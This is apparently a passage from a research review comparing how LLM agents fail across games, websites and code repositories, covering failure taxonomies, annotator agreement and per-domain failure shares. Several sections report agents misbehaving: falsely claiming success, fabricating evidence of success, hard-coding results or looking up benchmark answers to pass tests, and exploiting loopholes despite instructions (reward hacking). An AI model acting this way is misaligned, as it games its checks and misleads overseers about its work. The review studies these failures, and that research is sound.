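A gap of 42 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, even with samples of only 100. Tang and colleagues' sample includes 11 completed runs, but leaving them out raises the share of access problems only from 9% to about 10%.

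The browser probably matters more. Yang and colleagues got their official scores using a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable, but they drew the 100 failures from runs without it. Their 51% share would presumably be lower with the service. However, Tang and colleagues don't report using such a service, so it cannot by itself explain why their figure is so low.

The strength of the agent also affects the percentages. Suppose websites block 10 tasks out of 100 no matter which agent tries them. Blocked access then accounts for half the failures of a strong agent that fails 20 tasks, but only 15% of the failures of a weak agent that fails 67. OpenWebRL's main agent scored 67.0% on the benchmark, and the BrowserForge agent scored 33.3%. The scores come from different judges and setups, but a difference in skill would shift the percentages in the direction observed.

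The two studies also define access problems differently. Yang and colleagues include pages that fail to load, while Tang and colleagues count a run only if the agent's written reasoning mentions a barrier, such as a CAPTCHA or an "access denied" message. If a page only half loads and the agent keeps clicking without mentioning a barrier, the run would count as an access problem under Yang and colleagues' definition but as a click loop under Tang and colleagues'.

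A loop is a symptom, and blocked access is one possible cause, so both labels can fit the same run. For example, an agent may click the box on a CAPTCHA five times without any effect. A person looking for the cause would label this "access", but a rule that first checks for four clicks on the same spot would label it "click loop". Some of the 51% in one study and the 29% in the other may therefore be the same kind of event.

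The agents may also have differed in how often they actually looped. Yang and colleagues' harness reports when a click caused no visible navigation or when scrolling did not move the page, whereas the BrowserForge agent had to notice this from the next screenshot. Training without the harness's messages lowered success on Online-Mind2Web from 65.0% to 57.0%. The researchers didn't count loops in this comparison, but they built the messages partly to stop agents from repeating failed clicks.

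Tang and colleagues' failure categories probably include some successful runs. Their rule counted 11% of the sample as completed, but an automatic judge had passed 33.3% of the agent's runs on the benchmark. If the sample was typical, the judge would pass at least 22 of the runs in these categories. This is quite possible, since someone comparing products might return to the results page three times and still choose the right one. The 29% figure is best read as the share of runs that contained a click loop and were assigned to that category, not the share that failed because of one.

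### Agents that report success after failing

Another example from OpenWebRL shows that a failed web task can look finished. The agent had to find the five-star dentist closest to zip code 98011. It searched for dentists, applied the five-star filter and named one who was 0.2 miles away. Every click worked, but the site had measured the distance from Quincy, Washington, and the agent never entered the zip code. It assumed that Quincy was in the right area, the same kind of false premise that Zhao and colleagues found in terminal tasks.

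In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents mistakenly report success. They used a pipeline of AI agents to generate ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and checked the sites by hand. Scripts inspect the page after each action to see whether the agent has reached the milestones of its task. These sites are closer to games than to the open web, because the evaluator controls them and can tell when a report of success is false.

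Eight models attempted 149 tasks on the ordinary sites and on six altered versions. In the hardest version, some buttons that normally need one click needed two, because the first only selected them. The average checkpoint pass rate fell from 54.3% to 26.2%, and was only 31.3% when text on the page explained the new rule. Computer science students completed everything in both cases, in about eight steps on average.

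Even on the ordinary sites, agents claimed more successes than they had achieved. After the click rule changed, they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. The ratio might be different on live websites, but an evaluator would find it harder to notice false reports there.

The altered sites also caused more loops. On the ordinary sites, 58.4% of runs contained at least two identical actions in a row, compared with about 96% under either version of the double-click rule. One run repeated the same action 92 times. Two identical actions is a much lower threshold than BrowserForge's four clicks, so the 58.4% does not mean that web agents loop twice as often in this study. The comparison within the study is still informative because Bai and colleagues changed the rule and kept the tasks the same.

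Coding agents also make false reports. Zhao and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

### Behaviors that scores hide

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search transcripts for specified behaviors. They examined 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers). They also checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

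Some agents earned points without solving the tasks. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the benchmark's answers in a copy of the dataset or in a paper. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, several agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Other behaviors appeared in both successful and failed runs. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents almost never finished a run without at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task. This is a reason for caution about the 70% of GPT-5's failures that SWE-Bench Pro attributes to tool use. If nearly every run contains a tool error, a judge that must name one cause will often find a tool error to name, whether or not it caused the failure.

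The setup also caused problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into a barrier such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a code library it couldn't import. AssistantBench required a blank answer if agents couldn't find the information, but the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents instead answered with an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark scored as wrong. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks, but conflicting instructions make it unclear how many of those violations were the agent's fault.

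Failures with the same score can do very different amounts of damage. An agent that gives up and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying with the wrong card in a flight-booking task.

Recovery was associated with success here as well. When an agent corrected a failed tool call or a missed instruction during a run, it was 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Kapoor and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether fixing a particular failure would have led to success or only to the next failure. To find out, they would have had to save the state at each failure, correct the error and replay the rest of the run, which was beyond their computing budget. The same experiment takes much less computing in a text game.

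### Which failures have a counterpart in games

Of the failures seen in games, loops have the clearest counterpart in software engineering and web browsing. BrowserForge checks for four or more clicks on the same spot with no change in the page, which is close to how the TALES detector finds an agent that keeps sending a rejected command. The file-reading loops in SWE-Bench Pro are less similar, because the agent may search for different words or open different files, and each command may work as intended. A detector that requires identical commands and error messages would miss many of these loops.

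Agents also ignore feedback in both settings, but the feedback is sometimes late or missing. In the git case, the agent worked for more than 20 steps after its mistake before any error appeared, and 28% of the failed runs in that study contained no observable error signal. A game could imitate this by delaying or omitting some replies, but most of the games that researchers use don't.

False premises fall in between. The git agent was wrong about which directory it was in, just as an agent in a text adventure may think it is still in the kitchen. A script could have caught the mistake, since the current directory is easy to record, but someone would have had to know in advance that the directory would matter. A small game has few locations and objects to check, whereas a repository has thousands of facts that an agent might get wrong, most of them irrelevant to the task.

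Blocked access on the web has little counterpart in games. A locked door in an adventure game usually has a key somewhere, and finding it is part of the test. Website owners use CAPTCHAs to keep automated visitors out, so the best response may be to stop and tell the user, which most game scores don't reward. Giving up too early in games is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will give up at the right time on the web.

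Unstated requirements differ from a game's hidden rules because a player can try something and see how the game responds, while a coding agent may never see the tests used to score it. When Deng and colleagues removed the detailed requirements and interface descriptions from their tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

One of their tasks is to add Google Books as an extra data source for an online library. Under the full requirements, a function must be named "stage_from_google_books". An agent that saw only the original request could add a working feature under another name and fail the tests. The researchers attribute much of the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, although the missing details probably also made the tasks harder.

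Tests can also be too lenient, as the hard-coded answers in SciCode and CORE-Bench show. Both mistakes are less likely in a game whose program reads the final state directly.

Plausible but wrong patches account for over a third of Opus 4.1's failures on SWE-Bench Pro. The closest case in games is probably the ARC-AGI-3 run in which Opus 4.7 finished a level with a mistaken theory of how the game worked. The next level exposed the mistake because the theory no longer produced the right moves. In software engineering, there may be no later task that exposes the mistake. If the tests don't cover the faulty case, the patch counts as a success, and the mistake may surface only when someone uses the software.

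## Applying one error taxonomy to several environments

Most of the studies described so far used their own failure categories, which makes their results hard to compare. A single taxonomy for every environment would solve this, but only if annotators can apply its labels consistently and each label means the same thing in a game as in a repository.

### How researchers build a taxonomy

AgentRx, a taxonomy developed mainly at Microsoft, is a good example of the usual method. As Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENTRX*, they started with failed runs from three kinds of work: customer service for a shop, diagnosing faults in cloud services, and open-ended tasks with websites and files. They then took four steps:

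1. **Open coding.** Three annotators read the runs without a fixed list of categories. They marked every failure and described it in a short phrase based on what had happened.
2. **Finding the critical failure.** In each run, they identified the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered.
3. **Merging.** They combined related phrases into broader categories, and continued until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure.
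4. **Freezing.** They fixed the definitions and used them to label the remaining runs, including 45 from other studies that had played no part in shaping the categories.

For example, one customer service agent looked up a product and told the user there were 11 T-shirt options, but the tool's output showed a different number. An annotator might first label this "miscounted the T-shirts". After similar labels are merged, it would fall under "misinterpretation of tool output", along with misread server logs and web pages.

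The final scheme has nine categories. Labeling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours, which helps explain why so many of these datasets are small.

Taxonomies often shrink as researchers refine them. An early version of MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, had 18 failure modes in four categories (*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*). The later version, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), has 14 modes in three categories.

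### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To test a taxonomy, researchers have two or more people label the same runs independently. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading because annotators sometimes agree by luck, especially when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In the following invented example, Ana and Ben label 100 failed runs from a game and 100 from a repository as "loop" or "other".

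| | Game | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "loop" | 40 | 2 |
| Only Ana chooses "loop" | 10 | 10 |
| Only Ben chooses "loop" | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose "other" | 40 | 78 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the game, each annotator labels half the runs as loops. By chance, they would both choose "loop" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of runs and both choose "other" in another 25%. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.60. In the repository, each annotator labels only 12% of runs as loops, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.12² + 0.88² = 0.789 and kappa is close to zero. Ana and Ben agree on two of the 22 runs that at least one of them called a loop.

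A low kappa in a new environment can therefore mean that the label is unclear there, or partly that the failure is rare. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, since annotators can share the same mistake. Some researchers also revise their categories until the score is high enough. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), four language models label the same runs. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or renames categories and has the models label the runs again. Some of the final agreement may come from dropping the distinctions that were hardest to make.

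AgentRx reports a kappa of 0.87 to 0.93 across its three pairs of annotators, but only for 30 runs from the original three kinds of work. The 45 runs from other studies show that annotators could use the categories on new material, but not that they agreed on which ones applied. The evidence for MAST is more direct because Cemri and colleagues also measured agreement on agent systems that they had not used to build the taxonomy. Kappa was 0.88 after three rounds of labeling and discussion and 0.79 on the new systems, none of which was playing a game.

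### Which environments the main taxonomies cover

AgentErrorTaxonomy is one of the few schemes to include both a game and web tasks. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, applied it to 100 failed runs from ALFWorld, 50 from WebShop and 50 from GAIA, a set of research questions that often require web browsing. The taxonomy sorts errors by the part of the agent's process that went wrong:

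- **Memory:** the agent forgets or invents something, such as which rooms it has visited.
- **Reflection:** it misjudges its progress or the result of an action.
- **Planning:** it makes an inefficient plan or ignores a constraint.
- **Action:** it uses the wrong format or parameters, or its action doesn't match its plan.
- **System:** the run reaches its step limit, or a tool or the environment breaks down.

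The project page lists these errors but doesn't break them down by environment, so it doesn't show whether, for example, memory errors are more common in ALFWorld than in GAIA. The same researchers built AgentDebug, a tool that looks for the root cause of a failed run and gives the agent feedback. *AgentDebug* reports that this feedback raised task success by a relative 26% across the three environments. The categories evidently help with debugging in all three, but this result doesn't show whether annotators apply them equally well in each.

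In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analyzed about 10,000 runs by seven models in ALFWorld and three benchmarks of tool use and conversation. They sorted failures into three categories: planning and action, monitoring what is happening, and evaluating the outcome. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and models. But the three benchmarks other than ALFWorld are fairly structured, and none involves fixing code in a repository or operating a live website.

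*TRAIL* (2025), by contrast, covers software and web tasks but no games. Experts labeled the errors in its 148 runs turn by turn. According to *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), 117 of the runs came from GAIA, which leaves 31 from SWE-bench.

| Taxonomy | Runs | Games | Code repositories | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrorTaxonomy (Zhu and colleagues) | 200 | ALFWorld | None | Some, through GAIA; WebShop is simulated |
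| TRACE (Roy Chowdhury and colleagues) | About 10,000 | ALFWorld | None | None |
| MAST (Cemri and colleagues) | 150 used to build it | None | SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench | Some, through GAIA |
| AgentRx (Barke and colleagues) | 170 | None | Some software development | Yes |
| TRAIL (*TRAIL*) | 148 | None | SWE-bench | Some, through GAIA |

None of these studies applies its labels to a game, code repositories and live websites together.

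Another dataset, *Who&When Pro*, is much broader because its failures were created artificially. The researchers replayed the start of a successful run, injected an error and kept the result if the run then failed. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, including ALFWorld, with 18 error modes. Injecting the errors let the researchers know exactly what caused each failure. But they also chose which errors to inject, so the labels were bound to fit the failures.

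Injected errors can also be easier to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that help reveal the answers. In another benchmark, which mixes injected and natural failures, a classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but did better on the injected errors and worse on the natural ones.

### Which labels annotators agree on

Knowing a game's true state makes labeling easier only if the label's definition uses that state. Cui and colleagues built a repetition detector that follows a fixed rule, so it needs no judgment. The game state helps an annotator much less in deciding whether an agent was confused about its available actions, one of the example failure modes in *BenchTrace* (2026).

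Even human annotators can find it hard to agree on how an agent failed. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 12 failure modes to label 6,028 runs from 45 benchmarks, including software engineering tasks. Two people first labeled 200 of the runs, and their overall agreement (kappa) was 0.66. Kappa was below 0.5 for six of the modes, which the researchers combined into "others" in their results. A model labeled the rest of the runs, and its kappa against the human labels was 0.51.

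Labels seem to work best when they refer to something concrete. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that annotators found it easier to judge failures that left evidence, such as code that contradicted the final report, than failures in the agent's awareness of its own thinking. On the web, *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) could support labels for loops and interface errors in MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web tasks. In 50 unsuccessful runs from a version of WebArena, it found nine interface errors, but in 37 runs the labels were too coarse to identify the kind of mistake.

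Even when people agree on the labels, a model may not apply them correctly. The best versions of AgentRx's automatic judge chose the right category in 46–66% of runs, depending on the type of work. In the customer service runs, the most common category was "under-specified user intent", where the agent lacked information it needed from the user. Barke and colleagues give results by category for two versions of the judge, and neither version ever identified this category correctly.

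### When a label keeps its name but changes its meaning

Sometimes researchers use the same label in two environments but measure it differently. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) counts an ALFWorld or ScienceWorld run as looping if the agent takes the same action at least five times in a row, or if one action makes up at least half the run. It uses separate rules for WebShop. *ACCORD* (2026) uses a script with fixed rules to label failures in ALFWorld, but uses an annotator, who can choose several labels per run, for AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. Both choices are sensible, but a difference between environments could come from how the failures were labeled.

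An error label can mean different things in different environments, even when its definition stays the same. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs from ITBench, in which agents investigate simulated faults in computer systems. MAST lists repeated steps as a failure, but they appeared in over 90% of the model Kimi-K2's successful runs. This can be reasonable, since an engineer may also check the same measurement several times to see whether a system is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, possibly because it sometimes stopped investigating too soon.

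"Incorrect verification", where an agent wrongly confirms its own work, was a better sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which also applied MAST to runs by these models, found it in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. Part of this gap probably follows from the label's definition, since an agent that wrongly declares a task finished will usually fail it. For GPT-OSS-120B, the label also appeared in half of the successful runs.

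Other MAST labels don't fit every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It found no counterpart for MAST's repeated steps, lost conversation history or conversation resets, because those modes are defined for agents that share one process. Some other labels applied only with a different meaning, since the same act can be loyal to one person and a failure for another.

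### What a synthesis of 27 papers can show

Instead of labeling runs, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, compared the failures that other researchers had reported. They reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and grouped the failures into six clusters:

1. Wrong tools or wrong parameters.
2. Planning failures and broken constraints.
3. Declining performance in long tasks as the record of the run grows.
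4. Poor coordination between agents.
5. Safety and security failures when instructions are hostile or incomplete.
6. Measurements that don't show what researchers think they show.

Similar failures reported in separate papers are useful evidence that similar problems come up in many places, but weaker evidence that the same failures occur in games and in real software work. One paper might use "planning failure" for an agent that visits rooms in a poor order, and another for an agent that edits a file before finding the bug. Someone who groups the two papers together is relying on the names and descriptions, without checking whether one definition would fit both sets of runs.

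The papers are also not fully independent. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, built its taxonomy partly from failed runs and partly from earlier taxonomies, including MAST. Any similarity between its categories and MAST's is therefore partly a result of using MAST as a source.

Applying one scheme to all the runs is a harder test because the scheme can fail. When Barke and colleagues ran their automatic judge on all 1,022 runs in the MAST dataset, 7.6% got an AgentRx label with no counterpart in MAST. A synthesis limited to themes shared by the two taxonomies could easily have missed these cases. It also couldn't show how often a failure occurs, since the papers differ in how runs were chosen and counted.

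### Exploiting the scoring rule, from a boat race to code

Some failures are hard to find because they earn high scores. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by trial and error. The game gives points for hitting targets, but not directly for moving toward the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

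The agent had learned to do what it was rewarded for. The points were meant to encourage progress, but, as Google DeepMind (2020) later explained, they changed which strategy was best. In a game, an evaluator can reveal this by adding a second measure, such as whether the boat finished. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) did this with small test worlds that have both a visible reward and a separate measure of what the designers wanted. In the worlds where the reward and the separate measure differed, two standard learning agents became good at earning the reward but did poorly on the separate measure.

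Coding agents can also exploit their scoring rules. Their tests are the equivalent of the targets, and the agents that wrote plausible results directly into their SciCode and CORE-Bench programs earned points without doing the work. More recently, Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reported that an Anthropic agent in a study by the AI evaluation group METR exploited a loophole despite instructions not to cheat.

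*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, an informal study, tested the same five models from 2024 and 2025 on a chess task, a coding task adapted from METR's RE-Bench and two shutdown scenarios. Across these scenarios, OpenAI's o3 exploited loopholes by far the most, often even when told not to. This suggests that the tendency can carry over between environments, at least for one model. However, the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested.

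In both the boat race and the coding benchmarks, the agent earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Other parts of the failure are different:

- **What the agent knew.** The boat agent learned from points, and no one had told it in words to finish the race. A coding agent reads its instructions, so it may be disobeying a request that it can describe correctly.
- **What it could change.** The boat stayed within the rules of the game. A coding agent with access to a shell may be able to edit the tests themselves, if they are within its reach.
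- **How to prevent it.** Better rewards, or examples of people finishing the course, might have fixed the boat's behavior. A coding benchmark also has to keep its tests out of the agent's reach and check that the program works on cases the agent has not seen.

### The trade-off between broad and narrow labels

The label "exploiting the scoring rule" fits both cases because it leaves out how and why the agent did it. Most labels that fit many environments have this limitation. In AgentRx, two broad categories, failing to follow the plan or instructions and misreading tool output, together accounted for 41–67% of critical failures in each of the four groups of runs. A developer who learns that an agent "misread tool output" still doesn't know whether it miscounted T-shirts or misunderstood a server log.

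Narrower categories are more informative but often apply to only one kind of environment. Safety filters or access restrictions caused 20.5% of the critical failures in the web and file tasks, and none in customer service or cloud diagnosis. Missing information from the user caused a third of the failures in customer service and none in the web and file tasks. ALFWorld has no access restrictions, and its instructions state the goal directly, so neither category would be very useful there.

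Broad labels are also easier to apply automatically. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that language models could sometimes identify a broad category, such as a failure to recover, but struggled with narrower labels that required them to find the responsible turn or judge whether a later reply had fixed the mistake. A shared scheme of a few broad categories, such as TRACE's three or HORIZON's seven, may therefore look more reliable partly because annotators have to provide less detail.

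Some definitions fall between the two. *PrefixGuard* (2026) labeled 125 failed runs from each of four benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and WebArena. It defines "repeated unsuccessful repair" as at least two attempts to correct a problem, followed by evidence that the same problem remains. This covers an agent that rewrites a faulty function twice and one that tries two ways around a broken web form. It would also cover an ALFWorld agent that tries several names for the same object. The drawbacks are that an annotator has to decide whether the problem is the same, and the label doesn't record why the repairs failed.

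## Comparing how often each failure occurs

Researchers can compare how often each failure occurs in two environments if the same labels fit both. HORIZON, the benchmark from Wang and colleagues, allows this comparison across websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. Planning errors made up 94.9% of failures in the robot simulator and 74.9% on the websites. The environment may explain this gap, but so may the tasks, the harness and the mix of models, which also differed.

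### How HORIZON labels failures and measures task length

HORIZON sorts failures into seven categories:

- **Environment:** the surroundings change or malfunction, or the agent doesn't notice a change.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it, such as an exception.
- **False assumption:** the agent treats an unchecked belief as a fact.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps, puts them in the wrong order or carries one out incorrectly.
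- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in the text it can read.
- **History error accumulation:** the agent doesn't correct an early mistake, which then distorts later steps.
- **Memory limitation:** the agent loses information because the record of the run has grown too long.

To see how failures change as tasks get longer, Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by *H*, the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an *H* of 8, however many actions a particular agent takes. Counting the agent's actions would be misleading, since an agent can take 50 actions on a short task by repeatedly getting it wrong.

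They lengthen tasks in two ways. In both, *s* is the level of extension, and a basic task has *s* = 1:

- **Depth extension** inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as extra permission checks in an operating system. The new length is *H*(*s*) = *H*(1) + Δ(*s*), where Δ(*s*) is the number of added actions.
- **Breadth extension** joins *s* separate tasks into one. The new length is *H*(*s*) = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + … + *H*ₛ + ε(*s*), where ε(*s*) is the extra work of switching between tasks and checking them.

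For example, if three web tasks need 4, 5 and 3 actions, and switching between them takes 2 more, the combined task has an *H* of 14. In one of the actual combined tasks, the agent has to find out what customers think of a brush and how much the latest cancelled order and the latest pending order each cost.

A language model labels the failed runs. On a pilot set of 40, its labels agreed well with one human annotator's (a kappa of 0.84), while two annotators agreed less well with each other (0.61). The model therefore labels runs much as one person would, but another expert might disagree. The pilot set also averages only ten runs per domain, and the researchers don't report agreement by domain.

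### Failure shares in the four domains

The definitions allow several labels per run, but the published shares suggest that the judge gave each run one label.

| | Web | Operating system | Database | Robot simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 767 | 2,146 | 84 | 135 |
| Success rate | 24.1% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Failed runs | 582 | 1,282 | 53 | 78 |
| Planning errors, as a share of failures | 74.9% | 36.7% | 79.3% | 94.9% |
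| Memory limitation, as a share of failures | 6.2% | 15.1% | 0% | At most 5.1% |
| Planning errors, as a share of all runs | 57% | 22% | 50% | 55% |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows that planning errors ended about the same share of all runs in the robot simulator as on the web. They made up a much larger share of failures in the simulator because other failures ended only 3% of runs there, compared with 19% on the web.

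How often each failure occurs depends at least as much on the model as on the domain. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but their database and robot failures come only from GPT-5-mini. On the web, planning errors caused over 72% of failures for both models. In the operating-system tasks, they caused 57.7% of GPT-5-mini's failures but at most 32.3% of Claude's. Claude's failures there came mostly from the environment (44.3%) and instructions (23.4%).

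Memory failures also varied by model. They made up 10.6% of GPT's failures on the web and 24.6% in the operating-system tasks, compared with 2.0% of Claude's failures on the web and 2.2% overall. Someone who tested only Claude might conclude that memory limits hardly matter in long tasks.

As with blocked access on the web, one type of failure's share can rise just because other types become rarer. If all of GPT's operating-system runs with memory failures had succeeded, planning errors would have caused 77% of the remaining failures (57.7 ÷ 75.4), which is close to the figure for the web.

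The operating-system shares in the table are also less reliable than they look. Instruction failures reportedly made up 25.9% of all failures in that domain, but 23.4% of Claude's and at most 17.7% of GPT's. If each run has one label, the combined share can't be higher than both models' shares. One chart also names two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So small differences between HORIZON's percentages mean little, though these problems don't affect the robot results.

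### Why the robot's failures were nearly all planning errors

The simulation has a two-armed robot and a table with three colored cubes. The model can use four actions: return to the starting position, move a gripper to a given position, open a gripper, and close a gripper. The prompt lists the location of every object. The model writes the whole plan in advance, the simulator carries it out, and a person judges whether it worked.

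The model never sees the result of one action before choosing the next, so it doesn't act as an agent in the usual sense. It can't notice that a cube has slipped, and it has no long record of observations to forget, so almost any failure will look like a fault in the plan. The 94.9% figure is therefore partly a result of the setup, and is weak evidence about a game such as ALFWorld, where the agent has to explore and respond to what it finds.

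The category is also very broad, covering skipped steps, badly ordered steps, wrong parameters, commands that crash because of a syntax error, and strategies so inefficient that the agent runs out of time. SWE-Bench Pro would split these among several categories. In one HORIZON robot run, the plan had the gripper pick up a second cube while it was still holding the first. In a web run labeled as a planning error, the agent was supposed to show all customers but clicked the button to export the list. The robot's planner needs to track what the gripper is holding, but that would not help the web agent.

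The planning error category may also include failures that belong in other categories. To illustrate history error accumulation, Wang and colleagues describe a web agent that kept leaving the orders page without reporting the total it needed. Even after reading the total, $365.42, it browsed video games and eventually reached the 60-step limit. Yet the judge found history error accumulation only in the operating-system domain, where it caused 0.1% of failures, so it may have labeled similar web runs as planning errors.

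The choice of tasks could have raised the share of planning errors further. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run, then lengthened them. This suits a study of task length, but it excludes tasks with an obstacle that would stop the agent even in the short version, such as a menu it can't operate. An ordinary sample of web tasks might contain more of these failures, and so a smaller share of planning errors.

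None of HORIZON's four domains involves repairing a repository. The operating-system tasks come closest, since the agent also works in a shell, but they involve work like counting the word "error" in a set of log files. The agent doesn't have to understand a large codebase or write a patch that passes tests. HORIZON therefore can't show whether planning errors are as common in software engineering as in games.

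### How certain is the 94.9%?

The robot figure corresponds to 74 of 78 failed runs. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, shows how much it could vary by chance:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* = 74/78 is the observed share, *n* = 78 is the number of failed runs and *z* = 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The interval is 92.77% ± 5.22 percentage points, or roughly 87.5% to 98%. The lower end is well above the web share of 74.9%, so the small sample alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

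However, the interval accounts only for chance in which failed runs were sampled. Its formula treats all 78 labels as correct. If 10 of the 74 "planning errors" were actually misread instructions, the share of planning errors in this sample would be 64 out of 78, or 82%, which is outside the interval.

Collecting more runs would not correct the judge's labeling errors. With 7,800 failures and the same observed share, the confidence interval would narrow to about 94.4% to 95.3%, but the true share would still be 82% if the judge kept making the same mistake. To estimate labeling error, several people would need to label a sample of robot runs independently.

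The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Wang and colleagues ran each set of tasks three times, and their sets of longer tasks include the shorter ones, so some of the 78 failures are probably repeated attempts at the same task. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, even if every label is correct.

### The same harness in games and on the web

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven benchmarks in the same harness, generally with a limit of 20 steps, so its comparisons are not confounded by differences between harnesses. The tasks include a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles (in which the player works out the explanation for a strange story), web shopping and web browsing, all from AgentBench, a suite of agent tests.

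They use six failure categories. A "parsing failure" is output in a format the harness can't read, and a "tool invocation error" is a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a call with invalid parameters. A "reasoning deficit" is a valid action that makes no sense for the goal. The other three are running out of steps, context or time. These are the main shares for four models across the benchmarks:

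| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning deficit | 52.1% | 49.2% | 71.6% | 31.8% |
| Second category reported | Parsing failure, 16.9% | Step limit, 32.4% | Tool invocation error, 13.6% | Parsing failure, 37.8% |

These percentages are shares of labels, which differ from shares of failed runs because one run can have several labels. Suppose 100 runs fail, all with a reasoning deficit, and 50 of them also reach the step limit. That makes 150 labels, so the share for reasoning deficits is 67%, even though every failed run had one. HORIZON's percentages are apparently shares of runs, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

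Zhu and colleagues also analyzed each environment separately, and concluded that the failure mix depends on the task as well as the model. The success rates in the four AgentBench environments help explain why:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 62.2% | 73.6% | 51.2% | 29.1% |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 32.3% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
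| Web shopping | 52.0% | 40.4% | 40.6% | 32.0% |
| Web browsing | 26.6% | 36.2% | 10.7% | 4.0% |

All four models did better in web shopping than in the puzzles, and three of the four did worst in web browsing, so the two games don't form a group distinct from the two web environments. Combining the games into one category would hide large differences in difficulty.

The step limit also affected the models differently. In web browsing, DeepSeek averaged 19.9 steps, almost the maximum, while Qwen averaged 5.9 and usually stopped long before the limit. Many of DeepSeek's browsing failures must have involved the limit, even if something else went wrong first. DeepSeek averaged only 16.4 steps in web shopping, so a higher share of step-limit failures in browsing could simply mean that browsing takes more steps.

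These shares also have no published check on their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, the default judge, agreed almost perfectly with people about whether runs had succeeded (a kappa of 0.95), but this comparison did not cover why runs had failed.

### What changes the mix within one environment

Using one harness everywhere makes a comparison fairer, but the results may still depend on which one is used. Zhu and colleagues compared their scores with those from the original AgentBench harness. Llama-2-70B, an old open model, scored 5.6% in web shopping and 19.0% in web browsing under the original harness, but 54.9% and 0% under the new one. The change of harness reversed which task the model appeared to be better at.

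A harness can also remove a kind of failure almost completely. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to structured tool calls, which replaced a text format that had caused many parsing failures. A study that used the old format might have listed these failures as a typical weakness of agents working with databases.

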